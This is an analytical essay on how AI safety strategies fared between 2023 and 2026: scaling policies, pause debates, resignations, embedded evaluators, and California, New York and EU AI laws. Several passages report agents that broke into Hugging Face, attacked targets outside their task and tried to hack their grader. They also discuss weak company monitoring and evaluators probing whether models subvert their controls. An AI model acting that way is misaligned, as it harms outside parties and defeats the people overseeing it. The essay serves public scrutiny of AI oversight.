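People tend to misremember what they used to believe, so a record made at the time is valuable. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, when the first safety frameworks appeared. The experts discussed how AI might cause a disaster, what the field should do to prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made.

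The sample is small and uneven. McLean looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds who were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticized it. Everyone McLean approached already took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The questions changed along the way and not every topic came up in every interview, so if five people expressed a view, the other twelve didn't necessarily disagree.

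Even so, the interviews show that the trouble with relying on companies was foreseeable. Five interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was probably a bad thing, and three complained that the field was too close to the companies. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, thought educating the public was more reliable than hoping that companies would build AI safely voluntarily.

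Others were more hopeful. Ajeya Cotra described a good outcome in which tests of earlier models show that a dangerous one is coming, and the company has "already written down what they would do". Seven people stressed regulation. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. McLean found no consensus on what the field had got wrong.

The interviews also show how far some people's views later moved. Neel Nanda put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category, so he was already unsure of it before his team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully understanding models in 2025. Evan Hubinger had made a stronger claim, that interpretability was the only robust way to rule out deception in a model. If he still thinks so, disappointing results should worry him more than they worry Nanda.

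### The verdict on the 2024 plan

*Have we already lost?*, quoted earlier for its account of the plan in 2024, is the fullest admission of failure so far. Its author was involved in METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies and now thinks such policies are unlikely to make companies halt development. It notes that most companies' policies are weak, that Anthropic has retreated from its own, and that xAI had plausibly already violated its policy.

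Other parts of the plan had also gone badly. AI had advanced so fast that the author could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which left less time than the plan needed. Several ambitious research programs had not produced major results, including the Alignment Research Center's attempt to get models to reveal what they know and the effort to build "AI scientists" that answer questions without pursuing goals.

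By Lakatos's standard this is a real update, because the author names premises that failed and does not replace each one with an excuse. The author also admits to having been naive. One explanation deserves less credit. The author writes that the American election of November 2024 put AI governance on "hard mode", and that the new administration opposed much of what had looked promising. That is true, but the plan dates from mid-2024, when either party could have won. A plan that works under only one of two likely governments should have been given a lower probability of success from the start.

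A commenter argued that Anthropic could have won trust on the right by publicly fixing racial bias in AI models. That may be wrong, but if it is true, the right's hostility toward Anthropic was not just bad luck.

The hopeful half of the essay is harder to judge. The essay describes two of the setbacks as partly good news. It argues that fast progress has made the dangers concrete, which makes people more reasonable about them, and that America's quarrels with Europe have made European governments more likely to act on their own. Both points are plausible, but someone looking for good news can find it in almost any setback. By the same reasoning, slow progress should be discouraging, and few people in AI safety would have said that in 2024. The essay does list fast progress as bad news first.

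Two other reasons for hope could more easily be proved wrong. *Have we already lost?* reports that Anthropic has become competitive with OpenAI despite having less computing power, so plans in which it enters the age of superintelligence with a lead of six months to a year now look "substantially more plausible". The 2024 plan had treated winning the race by a wide margin as a distant second choice. Promoting it after the first choice failed revises the protective belt, but the revision is fair because people can check whether Anthropic has the required lead. The evidence so far does not favor the plan, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

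Another reason for the essay's optimism was that improvised safety methods had kept working on more capable models. Models were bad at acting covertly without much prompting, their written reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and nobody had seen them coherently pursue their own goals or deliberately sabotage a company's work. A few months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei describes the agents involved as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They seem to have been pursuing a good grade rather than a long-term aim, so the essay was not simply wrong. But anyone who shared its optimism in the spring should have been less optimistic by September.

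Finally, the author worries about the field's independence. Weighted by skill, Anthropic employed more of the field's talent than any other organization in 2024 and, in the author's estimate, more than half by 2026. That would make the whole field depend on one company's judgment, which profit or status might distort. One reader called this an exaggeration, because many safety organizations have nothing to do with Anthropic. Another thought it was false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. Neither the author nor these readers offer a count, so the claim that Anthropic's share has grown is better supported than the claim that it exceeds half.

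### Amodei and the 2023 pause

Amodei has moved toward slowing down, but he did not concede that earlier advocates had been right. He still maintains that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about how AI goes wrong.

This looks like the defense that only the timing was off, except that Amodei applies it to his opponents. In his account, they wanted the right thing too early, and he wanted it when it became useful. That is suspiciously convenient for him, but he did not invent the reason in 2026, because Anthropic made a similar argument in early 2023 for studying large models. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, partly agrees. He thinks no short pause in the last few years would have been useful in itself, and he would have supported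 one mainly because it would have made later pauses easier.

"Little sense" is still too strong. In the same essay, Amodei says slowing down would give society more time to deliberate about how to use AI, and the public could have done that in 2023 too, even though the models were weak. Research on weak models also had some value. OpenAI's 2023 study of weak models supervising stronger ones, for instance, addressed a problem Anthropic was still working on in 2026.

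Amodei's new position does better on Lakatos's test than his account of his old one. He names the developments that changed his mind, and his warning that misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is a risky forecast. The word "could" makes it harder to refute, but by the autumn of 2027 people should be able to judge whether models have such abilities. He has also changed what his company does by promising to admit embedded evaluators and delaying pretraining.

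### Testing without pausing

People who had worked on capability evaluations had hoped that tests would trigger pauses. Anthropic challenged that hope when it dropped its promise in February 2026. When Habryka declared conditional commitments dead, a defender replied that testing for dangerous abilities and adding suitable protections had changed how companies behaved. The defender also saw elements of this approach in California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, whereas campaigns for an immediate pause had made no progress.

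This reply replaces the narrow claim that companies will stop with a broader one, that they will test and protect. The broader claim partly described what everyone already knew, since Anthropic and OpenAI had added protections against biological misuse in 2025. But it also implied that they would keep doing so for new dangers, and OpenAI did in August and September 2026, when it tightened its security and restricted Astra's hacking abilities. At least one prediction from the revised claim has therefore succeeded. If a company released a model past its threshold without matching safeguards, that would be evidence against the claim.

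The defender did admit that political will to slow AI down as far as safety requires had fallen "well short" of what many people, the defender included, had hoped for. That matters because the broader claim does not provide the time that the 2024 plan was supposed to provide.

Habryka's own proposals need the same scrutiny. He wants governments to regulate AI directly, for example by making developers liable for harm or by stopping the construction of data centers. He concedes that such ideas have had only moderate success, but says he would have been surprised if many had become law by now, because support takes time to build. He doesn't give a new date by which he expects them to become law. He also counts it as progress that some members of Congress have proposed moratoriums on data centers, although he thinks many of their reasons are confused worries about the environment. If proposals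 that haven't become law count as progress for him, they should also count for the people who wanted evaluations in the law, who have gotten more passed than he has.

Both sides were also comparing unlike things. The defender noted that Habryka had compared one narrow project, getting companies to adopt scaling policies, with the whole range of ways to regulate AI. A category that broad will nearly always contain something that worked, so it would be fairer to compare one specific demand with another, or one general message with another.

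Habryka revised one of his claims during the exchange. He had said that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 was organized around its scaling policy. After the defender objected, Habryka said he had overstated this and that the policy's priorities were probably responsible for something like 15 to 20 percent of the work. He volunteered the new figure, which is a guess, even though it weakens his argument that the field had spent most of its effort on a failed idea.

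### When pause advocates were wrong

Max Tegmark and Elon Musk both said after the 2023 letter that they had not expected companies to pause, although the Future of Life Institute had called a pause its "central hope" at the time. Tetlock heard similar remarks from experts who, once they knew the result, remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

MIRI was more candid about both its failed research and its poor chances in policy. This is good practice, but an organization that expects to fail can't learn much from failing. MIRI would learn more if it specified what partial success would look like and when it expected to see it.

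Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more sweeping complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is that the case for AI doom can't be falsified. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics have told them that their work will destroy the world, so they have reason to want the critics to be wrong. They also object that there is no standard argument to answer, because no single text unites the field. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it was unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. That is fair, since nobody can run the experiment, but there still needs to be some way to show that the argument is wrong.

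In the more than three years since the 2023 letter, companies have trained many models far stronger than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe. How much this should count against the people who were worried depends on what they predicted. Suppose an observer gave equal credence to a worried view and to a skeptical view on which the chance of catastrophe by now was 0.1 percent. If the chance on the worried view was 10 percent, the observer's credence in that view should have fallen from 50 to about 47 percent. If the chance was 90 percent, credence should have fallen to about 9 percent. The lack of a catastrophe therefore refutes people who were sure of an early disaster but is almost no evidence against people who merely thought the risk was too high to accept.

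Alex Turner, a skeptic McLean interviewed, argued that models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want from a few words, unlike the "literal genies" of older warnings. He also predicted that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had asked it to. His observation about understanding has held up well, but his prediction has looked weaker since the summer of 2026, when agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A model that understands what people want can still do something else, and apparently no human wanted the harm these agents caused, though the break-ins fell far short of a takeover.

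### People who left

People give up more by resigning than by revising an essay, so a resignation is better evidence that their beliefs have changed. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

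On October 8, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. This goes further than most earlier departures because Bengio rejects the idea that careful people should work at these companies at all. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he had lost confidence in that company, but he joined Anthropic, another frontier company.

A resignation shows that a person holds a belief strongly, not that the belief is correct. Resignations are also easy to overcount, because leaving in protest makes news and staying doesn't. If even a tenth of the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had left over the following months, that would have been far bigger than two well-publicized departures.

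Whether Bengio's advice is good depends on what the staff could achieve by staying. A reader of *Have we already lost?* argued that technical work on today's models is much harder from outside, because most of the worrying behavior does not appear in small models. The companies also publish late or not at all, so outsiders may spend months on something a company already knows. Researchers who leave lose access to the large models and unpublished results, but they can criticize the company freely again, and it loses skills it would have used partly to build stronger models.

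Another risk, which Yudkowsky described, is that a company becomes less cautious as its most worried employees leave. The case of Dorothy Martin's group is no longer good evidence for this, but arithmetic supports it, at least at first. If 30 of a team's 100 members are very worried and 20 of those leave, the share of very worried members drops from 30 percent to 12.5 percent without anyone changing their mind. The company might respond by hiring more cautious people or treating the departures as a warning. Anthropic moved staff to safety work that autumn, but no public evidence connects this with Coxon's resignation.

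### Pay, funding and friendship

Many people suspect that money explains who changes their mind and who doesn't, and some of the facts behind this suspicion are solid. Employees of frontier companies often hold shares, and Anthropic's became far easier to sell after it went public in November 2026. Three of the people McLean interviewed worried that researchers at these companies had an interest in their employer reaching advanced AI first. Researchers' contracts could also limit what they said about their employer, in some cases for life. The clearest example is OpenAI's former exit agreements, which put departing employees' shares at stake.

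Those facts show that people had a motive and, in OpenAI's case, that a company used money to discourage criticism, but not that pay changed what anyone believed. Employees may well be more optimistic about their companies than outsiders are, but optimists are also more likely to take the job. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between optimists and pessimists, and 40 of the optimists and 10 of the pessimists join a frontier company. Even if nobody changes their mind, 80 percent of the researchers inside the company will be optimists, compared with 20 percent of those outside.

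People sometimes speak against their own interest. While still working at Anthropic, Drake Thomas admitted that he had oversold the company's promises. His admission shows that an employee can be candid, but it does not show how many of his colleagues kept quiet.

Critics have interests as well. Advocacy groups raise money from alarmed people. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safe AI and could hire some of the people he is urging to leave. MIRI would find it awkward to tell its donors that the danger had receded. None of this makes their arguments wrong. If such interests are a reason to doubt the critics, owning shares in Anthropic is at least as strong a reason to doubt its employees, because the sums are much larger.

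The effect of friendship is even harder to measure. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that people in AI safety did not think independently enough, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer to others without noticing. The field is so small that a person who announces that a colleague's strategy has failed may have to see that colleague at work, at conferences and at parties. This probably has some influence, but the evidence is people's impressions of each other. Elmore's suggestion that researchers favored technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work is also a guess.

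Better evidence would come from asking the same people the same questions before and after they join a company, receive a grant or resign. If their forecasts become more optimistic soon after they receive shares, pay has probably influenced them. If their public statements change the week they resign but their private forecasts changed long before, the job affected what they said more than what they believed. McLean's 17 interviews could be the first half of such a study, since they record what each person expected before the outcomes of most of these bets were known.

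## Whether outside checks and law can replace trust

If shareholdings, friendships or optimism influence what people inside a company believe, outsiders need promises that hold regardless of those beliefs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a classic work on bargaining, Thomas Schelling pointed out that a company benefits when others can sue it, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue.

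A loan contract works between strangers because the lender can see whether the borrower has paid, the borrower loses something by not paying, and the borrower can't change the terms alone. The table applies these three tests to the ways of holding an AI company to its commitments.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders see a breach? | What does a breach cost? | Can the company change the terms alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
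| Company policy | Only as far as the company reports it | Embarrassment, and perhaps some recruits | Yes |
| Outside review of a company's report | Only if the company gives the reviewer the evidence | A bad review, if the company lets it appear | Yes, by declining the next review |
| Embedded evaluator | Often, but the public sees only what is left after redaction | A bad report by someone who saw the evidence | Yes, unless a law requires the evaluator |
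| Statute | If it requires reports or allows inspections | Fines, or a ban on sales | No, though the company can lobby |

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause failed the last test, since the company could withdraw it by publishing a new version of its policy.

### What outside reviewers could establish

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in its models was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so this reassurance will not last as models improve.

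METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A test that often misses problems can't reassure anyone much. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's models are more dangerous than it says. If the observer's tests would catch 90 percent of such cases, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent, but if they would catch only 30 percent, it lowers it to about 15 percent.

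The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because the public sees only the reviews the company allowed.

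Anthropic gave METR much better access for its next review, including a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but said the models Anthropic had in mid-July might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Conditional commitments had always depended on companies to say when a model crossed a threshold, and here an outsider with access to the evidence publicly questioned a company's judgment.

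METR had been critical before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had received much the same complaint about its evidence more than once, but no reviewer could make it produce better evidence before training the next model.

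Better access also led to more redaction, and most of the best evidence in METR's November assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research was redacted. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

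### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test those by questioning the model.

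In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work and would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

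A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a narrower job. METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire is studying the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

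The other two organizations have published their terms in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behavior such as deception.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
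|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Two public reports | One public report, which Transluce controls |
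| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Other limits | Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

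Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule makes it hard for a worried employee to tell an evaluator something that management wants kept quiet.

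OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It also agreed to useful conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

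The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so under these terms Transluce could have reported its findings about that model to the board but not to the public.

Altman's September promise has therefore partly held. OpenAI let in capable outsiders within about two months, without being legally required to, but did not give them the access he had described. This also helps answer the earlier question about the race to the top, whether a rival would copy an expensive practice from Anthropic, since OpenAI copied this one in a weaker form.

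### Whether the evaluators are independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from auditing Anthropic, that it is too small for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that skeptics in the industry also point to financial ties, and that many safety organizations employ former staff of AI companies and accept free use of the companies' models.

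Gyges wrote this in September, so METR's reviews in October and November partly test it. METR was blunt about Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that friendship had not silenced METR, though it may still have softened some judgments. His point about authority has held up better, because Anthropic decides whether to act on anything METR finds.

A large commercial firm would have fewer personal ties to AI safety but more money at stake. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, and that it was paying directly because neither option existed yet. It also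 says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but an evaluator with a contract this large will find it hard to avoid financial dependence.

If every AI company paid into a common fund and an outside party chose the evaluators, evaluators would no longer risk their fees by writing a harsh report. The companies could set up such a fund voluntarily, but only a law could stop a company from leaving after a bad report.

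### Frameworks that became law

Supporters of conditional commitments often say that the voluntary frameworks succeeded by becoming law. Three laws bear this out to different degrees.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

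New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version also barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, dropped that ban.

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of the three. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to The Next Web, since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

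None of these laws requires a company to pause training when a model crosses a fixed threshold. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each company largely defines "acceptable" for itself.

California's law, SB 53, has a similar weakness. A company has to follow its framework, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did nothing to prevent that.

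A company can also choose which document the law applies to. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on the internal use of models, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. His position is understandable, because a company that can be fined for missing its own targets will set easier ones, but it leaves the stricter document voluntary.

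Penalties also have to be large enough to deter companies. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $300 million by delaying a model until it was safe. California's $1 million fine would not change its decision, even if the fine were certain. A European fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion, so delaying would be cheaper if the company had more than a 20 percent chance of having to pay it. A public finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more than California's fine would.

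Enforcement had barely begun by December 2026. In February, Fortune reported that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. California does not seem to have announced any penalty. New York's law was not yet in force. The European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and on December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests that led to the break-ins. If they are right, the Act does not apply to the stage of development where the most serious accidents so far have happened.

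The claim that the frameworks succeeded by becoming law is therefore only partly true. Lawmakers adopted the duties to publish, test and report, which companies had already found acceptable, but not the duty to stop. California's law came sooner than the roughly two years Karnofsky had allowed.

### New laws, a standards body and an accord

Amodei has outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Only the last two would directly slow a company down. In the House of Representatives, members of both parties back the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. Such a law would prevent a company from dismissing its evaluators after a bad report. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*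 (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Critics worry about regulatory capture because a company can help write the laws that govern it, even though it can't change them alone. Anthropic gave Congress its own draft bill, which later leaked. Mowshowitz considered it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin also objected that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

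Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis proposed one in July 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages regulate themselves. That authority can fine or expel a brokerage, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokerages to belong. Without a similar law, an AI standards body could publish a model's failing grade, but the model's developer could still release it.

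Elon Musk suggested that companies, including some Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted standards for measurement, channels for telling outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. None of the agreements with embedded evaluators is known to include such a duty.

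The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic had signed by mid-October, is looser. Anthropic describes it as a pledge by companies to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding promise. A vague common pledge can bring in companies that would otherwise have promised nothing, but it can also give a company that promised more an easier standard to meet.

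### Who trusts the companies

The American public is worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reports an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls measure fear of the technology more than distrust of the companies, since a person could think AI is developing too fast and still believe that Anthropic is doing its best.

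Olson concludes that distrust among people with influence over policy makes quick oversight unlikely. When four leading companies endorsed a possible slowdown in September, some investors and officials suspected them of trying to preserve their lead. Businesses that rely on cheaper open models feared losing them. Even Gavin Baker, a technology investor who thought Amodei was sincere, noted that Amodei's proposals would be good for Anthropic's business. People who distrust a company have more reason to want an outsider to check it, so Olson's conclusion makes more sense if they also distrust the outsiders.

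On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main argument, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

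The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. That range makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but also harder to interpret. A safety researcher may mean that Anthropic should slow down, while an accelerationist may mean only that Anthropic is no safer than the rivals it criticizes. "Safe" is also ambiguous, since it can mean safer than other companies or safe enough. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July index with a C+, and Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can be the best available option and still be insufficient.

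Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* 12 days after the statement. It addresses both grounds, though he did not frame it as a reply. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but maintains that its record supports its strategy overall. The pretraining delay and 14-day wait he announced in the essay address the charge of racing. But Anthropic adopted both voluntarily and can end them on its own, so they do not address the complaint that it withdraws its commitments.
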